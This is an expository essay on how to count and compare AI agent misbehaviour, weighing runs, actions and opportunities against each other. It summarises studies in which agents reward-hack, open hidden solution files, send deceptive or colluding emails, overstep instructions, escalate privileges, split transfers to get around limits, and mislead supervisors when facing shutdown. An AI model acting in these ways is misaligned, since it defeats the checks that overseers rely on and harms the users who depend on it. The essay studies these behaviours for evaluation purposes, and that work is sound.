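An *AI agent* is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as running a command, editing a file or sending an email. A *run* is one complete attempt by an agent at a task. AI evaluators call a model's disposition its *propensity*, to distinguish it from capability, and usually estimate it from what the model did over many runs.

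Evaluators choose the tasks, but the agent still controls much of its own opportunity to break rules. It decides whether to attempt a task, how many actions to take, and how long to persist after a setback. An agent that gives up after one failed command has had little chance to break a rule, so its clean record may reflect caution or merely inactivity.

### Runs, actions and opportunities

Suppose agent A takes 20 actions per run, with a 1% chance of a violation at each, and agent B takes 5 actions with a 2% chance. If the chances are independent, an agent that takes n actions with a chance p at each commits at least one violation in a share of runs equal to

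1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is 18.2% for A and 9.6% for B. A is therefore worse per run, although B is worse per action.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)*, apply the same formula to a personal assistant that handles dozens of tasks a day. With a 5% chance of an unsafe outcome per task, the chance of at least one in 50 tasks is over 92%. (The 5% is an illustration and not an estimate from their tests.)

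Neither the run nor the action is the same thing as an opportunity. Most of what an agent does is harmless, such as listing the files in a folder. Suppose the rule in question concerns changes to customer records, and that A makes two such changes per run while B makes one. The three denominators then give three different answers:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per run | 20 | 5 |
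| Record changes per run | 2 | 1 |
| Violations per 100 runs | 20 | 10 |
| Violations per 100 actions | 1 | 2 |
| Violations per 100 record changes | 10 | 10 |

A company that will give either agent the same list of tasks should look at violations per run, the agents' total tendency on those tasks, because that rate determines how many violations it will have to deal with. Violations per record change are closer to conditional tendency, and on that measure the agents are equal. If both changes were necessary to do the task properly, A's higher total is a consequence of finishing the work. If the second change was unnecessary, A created an extra opportunity for itself, which a rate per opportunity doesn't show.

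The number of actions is usually the worst denominator because the amount of work in one action is arbitrary. One agent may delete ten files with a single command while another deletes them one at a time. An agent could also halve its rate per action by looking at every file twice. Using the number of actions as an offset in a regression, as road-safety researchers do with distance, has the same problem.

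### When violations cluster within runs

The figures of 18.2% and 9.6% depend on the assumption that one violation makes another neither more nor less likely. Without that assumption, A's average of 20 violations per 100 runs could come from as few as 1% of runs, if A breaks the rule with every action in those runs, or as many as 20%, if it never breaks the rule twice in a run. For B the range is 2% to 10%. The ranges overlap, so the rate per action and the number of actions aren't enough to tell which agent misbehaves in more runs.

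Independence is doubtful. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the word game Wordle in series of ten games, with a memory of the earlier games in the series. They hid a file containing the solution among the files the model could open, and counted opening it as exploiting a flaw. Two of the five models never did so in this set-up. The other three, which played 20 series each, often needed several games to discover the file. But once a model had exploited the flaw, it was almost certain to do so again.

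Like contagion in accident records, this has two possible explanations. The first exploit might make a model more willing to cheat, or it might teach the model where the file is, which changes its opportunities but not its response to them. Telling every model the location at the start would help separate the two explanations. In either case, a model that stopped playing after two games would look more honest than one that played all ten, even if both would have opened the file in the fifth. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing the share of series with an exploit within the same number of games.

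Models can also rank differently by number of unsanctioned actions than by number of affected runs when the actions cluster in a few runs. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. If, hypothetically, one model had committed 11 of these actions in 2 runs and another had committed the other 8 in 8 runs, the first would have more actions and the second more affected runs. Which had the higher rate per run would still depend on how the 122 runs were divided between them. Comparing models therefore requires each model's total runs, affected runs and unsanctioned actions. It also requires the number of occasions on which each model could have taken such an action, since one may have had easier tasks or stopped sooner.

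### Emails in a simulated market

How common misaligned behavior appears can depend heavily on the unit counted. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026), AI models, typically four at a time, ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year and could email each other. The researchers classed an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. By this standard, 12.58% of 2,583 emails were misaligned. There was at least one misaligned email in 59 of the 79 agent-runs (one model operating one business for a year), or 75%, and in all 20 simulations.

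All three figures are correct, but the last is nearly uninformative because each simulation contained an average of 129 emails. If only 3% of emails had been misaligned, independently of one another, 98% of such simulations would still have contained at least one. The 75% figure for agent-runs is lower than independence would predict. An agent-run contained about 33 emails on average, and if each email had independently had a 12.58% chance of being misaligned, about 99% of agent-runs would have contained at least one misaligned email. The lower figure suggests that misaligned emails were concentrated in some agent-runs, that many agent-runs contained few emails, or both.

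To allow for clustering, Li and colleagues resampled whole simulations instead of single emails when they calculated the uncertainty of the main figure. This gave a 95% interval from 8.9% to 16.6%. Treating the emails as independent would have given an interval a third as wide, from about 11.3% to 13.9%.

Comparing the 13 models is harder. Their rates ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, but the number of emails ranged from 21 to 469, partly because the models differed in how much they wrote and probably in how many simulations they joined. For the model with 21 emails, one email changes the rate by almost five percentage points. The models also had different correspondents. The odds that an email was misaligned were 1.65 times as high if the sender had received a misaligned one from the same correspondent among the previous five. A model that happened to trade with dishonest competitors could therefore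 look worse than an identical model that traded with honest ones.

Emails also differ in whether they give the model an opportunity to lie. About 65% of the misaligned emails, or roughly 210, contained false factual claims. That is 8% of all emails, but about 24% of the 877 emails that made a factual claim. A model that sends many short messages saying "thanks, sounds good" will lower the 8% figure without becoming more truthful.

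### Counting the occasions on which a rule applies

Robotics researchers have gone further by building the opportunity into the measure. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, tested seven AI models that control robot arms in two simulators, one with kitchen tasks and the other with tabletop tasks. They wrote safety rules with a condition and a requirement. For example, once the robot has grasped an object, it must hold it steadily until it releases it. Software checks at every moment whether the condition has become true, which counts as a *triggered event*, and whether the robot then meets the requirement. The main measure is

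violations of the rule ÷ triggered events for the rule

Measuring risk per triggered event changed which problems looked most serious. Collisions were the most frequent violation in the kitchen, but the requirement to release objects so that they settle safely had about the same risk per event, though it applied far less often.

The relationship between skill and safety differed between the simulators. On the tabletop tasks, models that completed more tasks committed fewer violations per triggered event (correlation −0.99). On the kitchen tasks, models that completed more tasks tended to commit more violations per triggered event (correlation +0.66), and Huang and colleagues conclude that the most capable models can be the least safe per opportunity. But only five models attempted the kitchen tasks, so chance could easily produce a correlation of that size.

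They also argue that capable robots doing more can't explain the kitchen result, because the measure divides by the number of triggered events. But their overall rate pools all the rules, so it has the same weakness as a count of Cara and Dan's padded claims that ignores the receipts. A robot that gets further through a task will meet more of the rules that apply near the end, and if those are harder to follow, its overall violation rate will be higher. The rates for each category of rule are safer to compare, but even those combine easy and difficult objects, and violations per triggered event rose from about 0.03 on the simplest kitchen tasks to 0.075 on the longest ones.

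Some rules apply only after an agent makes a mistake. One requires a robot that has hit a door or drawer to pull back and return it to a safe position. Suppose a clumsy robot hits ten doors and recovers from nine of the collisions, while a careful robot hits one door and fails to recover. Their failure rates are 10% and 100%. Because the rate measures recovery from collisions, an evaluator has to report the number of collisions alongside it.

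After touching raw food, a robot must not touch clean things until it has been sanitised. The models violated this rule between 1.15 and 1.96 times per triggered event. This rate can exceed 1, and so isn't a share, because one contact with raw food can lead to several later violations. The tasks caused the contamination, so here the number of triggers reflects the design of the test and not the robot's choices.

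### The agent that acted most

A model can also lower its exposure by asking a question instead of acting. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 69 routine software maintenance jobs, such as deleting an old branch of a project or restarting a service. Each instruction had 32 versions, which differed in how clearly they stated the action and its target and in how much damage a mistake could do. The correct action was the same in every version.

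The researchers compared the system before and after each run. A run was a *safe success* if the agent did what the user intended and nothing else. The agent *overstepped* if it changed the wrong object or did more than necessary. In the remaining runs it did neither, often because it asked for clarification. The table shows the results for five combinations of a model and the software through which it acted. The last column is the share of runs in which the agent overstepped divided by the share in which it acted.

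| Model and software | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4, OpenCode | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% |
| Codex-5.1-mini, OpenCode | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
| Codex-5.1-mini, Codex | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenCode | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% |

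DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes, the most overstepping and the most actions on wrong targets (31.8% of runs). But in the runs where it acted, it tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code for the lowest rate of overstepping. The denominator is easy to miss in such a result. Agents violated a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, but the paper's abstract gives these figures simply as shares of runs.

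The two columns on overstepping give misconduct per opportunity offered and per opportunity accepted. The researchers gave every agent the same instructions, so overstepping as a share of all runs fairly measures how often each agent oversteps when free to act or hold back. Overstepping as a share of the runs in which the agent acted is harder to interpret because the agents chose to act on different instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code acted in 65% of runs when the instruction named a unique target, but in 36% when the target was vaguest. DeepSeek-v4 acted in over 80% of runs in both cases.

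Across all five combinations, the share of acted runs that were safe successes fell from 67.9% with the clearest targets to 8.6% with the vaguest. DeepSeek-v4 therefore had a harder set of acted runs but still tied with Claude Haiku 4.5. This suggests that it may have overstepped less often than Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same level of clarity, but confirming this would require separate results for each level. When it acted, however, DeepSeek-v4 chose the wrong target more often, in about 38% of runs compared with 27% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

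Which agent is better depends on how much harm a mistake does. Per 100 runs, DeepSeek-v4 produced about 15 more safe successes than Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code and about 19 more cases of overstepping. If each success is worth one unit, the extra activity is worthwhile only if each case of overstepping does less than about 0.8 units of harm. Deleting the wrong temporary file might do less harm than that, but deleting a production database would do far more.

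Inaction takes different forms. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 44.5% of its runs in Claude Code. Codex-5.1-mini asked one in 31.8% of its runs in Codex but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after analysing the problem or describing a plan. Evaluators should count questions separately from stopping, because a question lets the user supply the missing detail. However, asking was unnecessary when the instruction was already clear.

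### Refused tasks and abstentions

Leaving refused tasks out of the denominator can also make an agent look better. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models three times on each of 41 office tasks in a simulated company. In one task, the agent had to correct a patient's allergy record and tell the clinic it had done so, but the system rejected the change. Telling the clinic the record was up to date counted as a violation.

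Of 2,337 runs, 33 produced no usable answer, either because the model refused to start or because of a technical failure. Sadon and colleagues excluded these runs and found violations in 918 of the other 2,304, or 40%. They acknowledge that this favours a model that refuses to start a hard task. Excluding a run amounts to assuming that the model would have committed violations at its usual rate, which is too low if it refused the tasks most likely to lead to violations.

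How the unanswered runs are counted made little difference in this case. The overall rate would be 39.3% if none of the 33 runs counted as violations and 40.7% if all of them did. For Claude Opus 5.5, which had three unanswered runs, the range is 21% to 24%. If a model refused a third of its tasks, an evaluator would need compulsory tasks or a selection model to get a useful figure, as with people who skip exam questions.

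Doing a task badly is a more important way of avoiding violations in this benchmark. Amazon's Nova Pro had a violation in 28 of its 122 answered runs, almost the same rate as GPT-6 Astra's 27 of 123. But GPT-6 Astra completed 88 runs correctly and Nova Pro only 30. Another 64 of Nova Pro's runs had no violation but missed the goal, for instance because of a wrong answer. Nova Pro had almost one run with a violation for every correct run, compared with about one for every three for GPT-6 Astra. A company that needs a certain amount of work done should care about that ratio as well as the rate per run.

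The researchers also included some legitimate requests that looked like the suspicious ones, and counted refusing them as a violation. This prevents a model from getting a perfect score by refusing everything. Only seven runs failed this way, so the models' low scores for correct work mostly had other causes.

#### Scoring a model that says it doesn't know

Tests of factual knowledge have a similar problem when a model can decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests reward guessing, because a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score zero. In its summary of the paper, OpenAI compared two of its models on a set of short factual questions:

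| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, answered a slightly larger share of all the questions correctly. But among the questions each model attempted, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 46% of the time and o4-mini 24%. Gpt-5-thinking-mini may have attempted only the questions that were easy for it. As with the problems Kira skipped, the record gives only bounds. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had attempted every question, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 22% to 74%.

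Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right then expects to gain

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so it pays to answer only when the chance of being right is above 75%. A threshold of zero removes the penalty and restores the usual incentive to guess.

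With a 50% threshold, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 points per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −51. Both would have scored higher by declining every question. But the penalty wasn't in their instructions, and they might have answered less often if it had been. A test that states the threshold measures how well a model can judge its own knowledge when told that wrong answers lose points. To measure how often it guesses by default, an evaluator has to leave the penalty out of the instructions and report the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers separately.

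### What to do with runs that contain cheating

An evaluator measuring a model's capability has to decide how to score runs in which the model cheated. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR got 11.3 hours when it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

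Suppose, for example, that a model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It succeeds honestly in 40, fails honestly in 30 and cheats in 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (40 out of 70) if the evaluator discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, is therefore shorter than 20 hours under the first rule and longer under the other two. If success declines slowly as tasks get longer, the time horizon can differ greatly between the rules.

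The three rules for scoring runs with cheating measure different things. Counting them as failures measures how much the model gets done honestly when nobody prevents it from cheating. This understates its capability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Accepting them measures how often the model gets past the scoring system, which is weak evidence of its ability to do the work. Discarding them assumes that the model would have succeeded honestly in those runs as often as in the others.

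That assumption is doubtful if models cheat more when a task is hard. Roth and colleagues made three games harder in five steps, for example by adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi, and found that most models exploited flaws more often as the games got harder. If the same is true of METR's tasks, discarding runs with cheating removes many that the model would have failed, so the remaining runs overstate its ability. METR does not consider its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, and it had already warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

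Rerunning the same tasks without the flaw that the model exploited would be more informative, because the model would then have to succeed honestly or fail. Until someone does this, the spread from 11.3 to over 270 hours is the most useful result, because it shows how little we can learn from the runs about what the model can do honestly.

### Coding agents whose users choose the tasks

Users choose most of a released agent's tasks, so differences between agents in the kinds of task they do mostly reflect what people use them for. Adjusting for those differences therefore doesn't remove part of the disposition being measured. The best public records are of *pull requests*, proposed changes to a software project that someone then merges or rejects.

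In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied 7,156 GitHub pull requests by five agents. Overall acceptance ranged from 61.6% for Devin to 77.9% for OpenAI Codex. Acceptance also varied by type of task, with projects accepting 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features and 66.0% of bug fixes. The mix of tasks differed between agents. New features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's pull requests and 29.2% of GitHub Copilot's, while Copilot did more bug fixes.

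The mix of tasks explains little of the difference between agents here, although Pinna and colleagues rightly warn that it could make an overall comparison misleading. New features and bug fixes had almost the same acceptance rate, so the balance between them hardly affects an agent's overall rate. Together they made up between 57% and 75% of each agent's pull requests, and the average acceptance rate for everything else was about 75%. That 18-point difference in share would change an agent's overall rate by less than two percentage points, whereas the agents' overall rates differed by up to 16 points.

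Comparing the agents within each type of task still shows where they differ. Projects accepted 83.0% of Codex's bug fixes and 80.4% of Cursor's, but only 45.6% of Devin's. Devin had a higher acceptance rate than Codex for changes to tests, 64.7% against 59.6%. After a strict correction for 64 comparisons, only six differences were statistically significant, and five of those concerned bug fixes. Claude Code had the highest acceptance rate for documentation, 92.3%, but this was based on 12 acceptances out of 13.

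#### Which pull requests count

The choice of pull requests matters more than the mix of tasks. Pinna and colleagues counted only merged or rejected pull requests that a person or program other than the author had reviewed or commented on. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, used a later and larger collection of 71,677 pull requests and counted those still open as not merged. Codex's acceptance rate is 10 points higher than Copilot's in the smaller set (77.9% against 68.0%) and 32 points higher in the larger one (82.9% against 50.8%). The sets also differ in other ways, including the period they cover, so the choice of pull requests may explain only part of the difference between these gaps.

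A study that includes only reviewed pull requests selects them by what happened after the agent did its work. In Russo (2026), *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, only 39.7% of the agents' pull requests received a review or comment from anyone but the author, and people or programs merged more than half of the accepted pull requests within six minutes. If users quickly merge an agent's simple changes and discuss only the doubtful ones, such a study will include mostly doubtful changes.

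Pooling the agents can also reverse a result. Yu and colleagues looked at pull requests with a line crediting a co-author, which some agents add automatically. Projects merged 55.6% of the pull requests with the line and 77.5% of those without it. But Codex supplied about half of the pull requests, had a high merge rate and almost never included the line. When Codex was excluded, pull requests with the line had a merge rate 23.7 percentage points higher than the rest. This isn't evidence that crediting a co-author helps, because Copilot's gap of 41.9 points disappeared when Yu and colleagues compared pull requests in the same project that contained more than one saved change.

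#### One agent per project

Differences between projects are harder to control for than differences between types of task. Some projects merge almost anything and others reject most outside contributions. If the lenient projects mostly use Codex and the strict ones mostly use Devin, Codex will have a higher acceptance rate even if the agents write equally good code.

Russo studied the *repositories*, the online stores that hold each project's code. Differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests waited for a decision and, on the scale of the statistical model, about a quarter of the variation in whether projects rejected them. These figures adjust for the agent, the type and size of the change, and features of the repository such as its popularity. Knowing the repository therefore helps predict both the wait and the decision,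 even when the agent and the type of task are known.

Comparing agents within the same repository would separate the effect of the agent from that of the repository, but only 8.3% of the 2,807 repositories (about 230) had received pull requests from two or more of the five agents. In the rest, the two effects are mixed. The 230 may also be unusual. Among repositories with enough pull requests to analyse, differences between repositories accounted for 21% of the variation in waiting time where several agents had worked and 47% where only one had.

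Users can bias even a comparison within one repository. Someone with access to two agents may give the difficult bugs to the one they trust more, which would lower its acceptance rate. They may also correct one agent's work before submitting it. A project could avoid the first problem by randomly assigning incoming tasks to agents, and the second by fixing in advance how much help people may give.

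A study comparing agents would have to count every task it assigned. Pull request records begin only after an agent decides to submit a change, just as police stop records begin only after an officer decides to stop someone. Suppose two agents each receive 100 bugs. The first submits 90 fixes and the project accepts 63, while the second submits 50 and the project accepts 45. The second agent has the higher acceptance rate, 90% against 70%, but the first has fixed 18 more bugs.

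## Measuring an AI agent's tool use and response to planted opportunities

A *tool* is a program outside the language model that an AI agent can call, such as a calculator, a search engine or a payment system. Developers want to know whether an agent calls tools too readily, because every call takes time and costs money, and some can do damage. They can't learn this just by counting calls, because the count depends on how much outside help the tasks require, what the model can do without the tool, and how inclined the model is to call the tool when it has a choice.

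An evaluator can isolate the inclination by first running every task without tools, to find out which ones the model solves unaided. The evaluator then runs the tasks again with the tool available and scores the calls separately for the two groups. A call on a task the model could have solved alone is *overuse*, and failing to call on a task it couldn't solve is *underuse*. Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks:

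| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved unaided | 80 | 40 |
| Calls on those tasks | 14 (17.5%) | 4 (10%) |
| Calls on the other tasks | 16 of 20 (80%) | 44 of 60 (73%) |
| All calls | 30 | 48 |

Model B calls the tool more often but overuses it less. Its higher count comes from the 60 tasks it can't solve without it. If each model had needed the tool on half the tasks and kept its own calling rates, A would have made about 49 calls and B about 42.

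The two overuse rates still cover different tasks. The 40 that B can solve are probably the easiest, while A's 80 include harder ones. Suppose A calls the tool on 4 of the 40 tasks that both models can solve and on 10 of the 40 that only A can solve. Both models then overuse the tool on 10% of the shared tasks. The rest of A's overuse is on harder tasks, where it may have good reason to check its work. Evaluators should therefore also compare overuse on the tasks that all the models can solve.

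### How well calls match need

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to four small open models. Each model attempted each of 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions ten times without tools, and a task counted as needing a tool for that model if it failed at least once. The researchers then offered a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether the model called it. Depending on the model, it called a tool it didn't need or didn't call one it needed on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

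The following shares for arithmetic come from the counts that Cheng and colleagues report.

| Model | Needed the calculator | Called it | Called when not needed | Called when needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 49% | 45% | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 18% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 19% | 14% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52% | 28% | 31% | 25% |

Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B called the calculator about equally often, though Llama 3.1 8B needed it on almost twice as many problems. Llama 3.2 3B called it slightly more often when it didn't need it than when it did. A model's behaviour on arithmetic also didn't predict its behaviour on other tasks. Qwen3-8B's errors on arithmetic were mostly unnecessary calls, but on factual questions it more often failed to call a tool when it needed one.

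To find out why, Cheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether it needed the tool. The classifiers worked fairly well on arithmetic for most models and less well on factual questions. The researchers conclude that most mismatches arise because models don't act on their internal signal of whether they need the tool. However, a classifier may extract information that the model doesn't use when deciding whether to call the tool.

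### Where to draw the line

Whether a call counts as unnecessary depends on how reliable the model has to be without the tool. A model with a 95% chance of solving a problem has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts, so Cheng and colleagues' rule will often class such a problem as needing the tool. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) used a much looser rule, classing a question as simple if the model got it right in at least four of eight attempts without tools.

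They tested 16 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and report an average of 0.93 tool calls per simple question. Models called tools almost as often on simple questions as on hard ones (an average of 0.53 and 0.58 calls per question for the leading commercial models). This is good evidence that need had little influence on whether a model called a tool. But some calls on simple questions were probably sensible. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right only 71% of the time on the questions that counted as simple for it, so it had reason to use a calculator.

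A model may also need help that the tool can't give. If a model has a probability q of being right without the tool and r with it, a right answer is worth v, and a call costs c, then calling is worthwhile when

(r − q)v > c

Runs without tools measure only q. On the hard questions, access to tools raised Gemini 3's accuracy from 12% to 63% and GPT-5.2's from 11% to 17%, but lowered Llama 3.2 3B's from 23% to 9%. An evaluator could estimate r with a third set of runs in which the model has to use the tool.

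On simple questions, accuracy fell when tools were available, by an average of 3 to 14 percentage points in the three groups of models tested. Part of the fall may come from using the same eight attempts both to classify the questions and to measure unaided accuracy. Some questions will count as simple because the model was lucky, and it would do worse on those in new attempts, with or without tools. Using separate runs for classifying the questions and measuring accuracy avoids this. But luck can't explain the largest falls, such as Llama 3.2 3B's from 89% to 39%.

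Zeng and colleagues also trained a model to answer correctly with few tool calls. Its tool use fell by 82.8% while its accuracy rose slightly, which suggests that most of the calls had been unnecessary. The result also shows that training can change how readily a model calls tools without reducing what it can do.

### Tools that change answers without a call

A tool can affect a model that never calls it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 questions, with and without a tool that was related to the subject but didn't help answer the question. For example, they asked for the capital of Australia and provided a tool that looked up facts such as a city's current population. The models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it.

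Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 23.4% when it had an unnecessary tool, though it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. It correctly identified an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tool, but replied that it could only provide weather information when it had a weather tool. Grok 4.1 Fast called the unnecessary tool in 16% of trials and still answered every question correctly. If we counted only unnecessary calls, Flash-Lite would look better than Grok.

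The problem also affects evaluations that first run each task without tools. These runs show what a model can answer without a tool, but its answers may change when one is available. Evaluators therefore have to record both whether the model called the tool and whether its final answer was right. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope to the instructions raised the share of correct answers by up to 45.6 percentage points, so the models evidently still had the knowledge.

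### Escalating after a failure

Some tools give an agent more power than others. To check an appointment, an agent could use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that also opens every email and file. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents choose the more powerful kind when they don't need it. In each of 544 simulated scenarios, an agent had three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, any of which could do the job. The researchers made calls to the lower-privilege tools fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and watched what the agent did over five turns.

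A case counted as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. It also varied with the kind of power the tool gave. Qwen3-8B used a tool that bypassed a safety check in 87% of the relevant scenarios, but used one that affected more people or systems than necessary in only 37%.

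Failures made escalation more likely. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in 5 of 544 cases (0.9%), after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Excluding cases that had already escalated, at most 539 can have reached the second stage and at most 526 the third, so the escalation rates at those stages were at least 2.4% and 6.7%.

Because the researchers injected the errors, the number of failures didn't depend on how well an agent used the tools. Outside such a test, a weaker agent may cause more failures itself, for example by entering a date in the wrong format, and so have more occasions to escalate. Suppose two agents both escalate 1% of the time at first, 2% after one failed tool and 7% after two. If lower-privilege tools fail 10% of the time for the stronger agent and 50% for the weaker one, the stronger agent will escalate in about 1.3% of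 tasks and the weaker one in about 3.7%. The weaker agent escalates nearly three times as often, although both respond to each failure in the same way. The difference would be smaller if the weaker agent also gave up sooner.

Training an agent to refuse harmful requests doesn't necessarily make it more careful about privileges. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B's score for carrying out harmful requests fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its over-privileged rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privileges worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's over-privileged rate to 27.0%. An evaluator therefore shouldn't infer how an agent handles one kind of opportunity from how it handles another.

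### The same request with and without tools

Evaluators can also keep the opportunity the same and change only whether the agent can act on it. In Yu, Carroll and Bentley's *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B handled requests to transfer money in a simulated bank. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum to get around it. Each model received the same requests without tools, with tools that let violations through, and with tools that blocked them.

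With tools, Llama violated the rules in 63% of ordinary cases and in 85% of cases that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. Mistral's rates were 0% and 76%. In one example, a model without tools refused to send $2,000 because the sum exceeded the limit, but with tools it sent two payments of $1,000.

The abstract describes a change from perfect compliance to violation rates of up to 85% across 1,500 scenarios. The 1,500 counts every combination of request, condition and model, and there were only 250 different requests. Compliance without tools also wasn't perfect for every model. Models without tools couldn't make a transfer, so the test could only score what they wrote. Llama wrote nothing that violated the policy, but Mistral did in 18% of the requests that required arithmetic and 18% of those that described an emergency. Its violation rate for emergencies was also 18% with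 tools. The experiment shows that a written refusal is a poor guide to what a model will do with tools, but it doesn't measure how much tools raise the violation rate, because models without them had no way to make a transfer. A fairer control would ask the model to write the transfer command it would issue, in a setting where the command isn't executed.

Yu and colleagues also report that Llama attempted violations in 82% of the arithmetic cases but completed them in only 41%, and they attribute the gap to the blocking. The second figure is exactly half the first, possibly because of the denominator. With 50 runs in each of the two settings with tools, 41 completed violations would be 82% of the runs in which completion was possible, but 41% of all 100 runs.

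### Optional shortcuts

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in the data that agents had to analyse. Seven agents each worked on 180 versions of three prediction tasks. An agent could see its score on a public test set, but a hidden set without the shortcut showed whether its method worked. Two AI judges decided whether each final solution was *reward hacking*, meaning that it raised the score without achieving the purpose of the task.

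They classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, but the rate depended heavily on the shortcut:

- In one task the same people or devices appeared in the training data and the public test set, so an agent could look up their past values (82.5%).
- In another, each public test case had near-copies in the training data with the same answer (72.5%).
- In the third, the labels were coin flips that nothing could predict, so an honest agent would have to report that it had found no pattern (16.3%).

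Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate of any agent, 20.8%, but it seemed honest mostly because it did little work. It recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs, and its rate in the other 79 was 46.8%, close to GPT-5.4's 50.0%.

The 82.5% probably includes some reasonable modelling. An agent that averages a device's past values uses only the training data, much as a road-safety analyst adds a personal term for each driver. This is sensible if the same devices will appear in future, and the basic instructions didn't say otherwise. The judges were also told to count a solution as reward hacking if it came from ordinary optimisation, with no deliberate exploit, and failed on the hidden data.

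A second version of the instructions warned agents against such shortcuts, including this one. The average rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%, though GPT-5.4's fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. The 54.0% rate is better evidence of willingness to cheat, because those agents had been told which methods were invalid.

### Removing the opportunity

A low rate of misconduct means little if the agent had nothing to gain, and a high rate may have causes other than the opportunity. *AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore varies motive and opportunity separately. It adapts the *fraud triangle*, the criminological theory that people commit fraud when they are under pressure, perceive an opportunity and can justify the act to themselves. In each of 35 simulated office jobs, an agent comes across a threat, such as its own planned shutdown, and a *perceived opportunity*, such as a chance to mislead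 its supervisors. The opportunities allow seven kinds of misconduct: reward hacking, deception, gaming evaluations, subverting controls, sabotage, influencing people, and manipulating the development of AI systems.

Ten models attempted each scenario 25 times. The researchers then removed the threat, the opportunity or both. The figures below are the percentages of runs with misconduct for four of the models.

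| Model | Both present | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1 | 34.9 | 34.5 | 0.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3 | 9.5 | 31.2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3 | 2.3 | 18.1 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The near-zero rates in the last column show that the models rarely misbehaved without a planted cause. For GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.20, opportunity mattered much more than threat. Gemini 3.1 Pro still misbehaved in about a third of runs without the planted opportunity. It must have found or made another one, unless the judge was wrong in many of those cases. So even a carefully designed scenario may not determine which opportunities an agent has.

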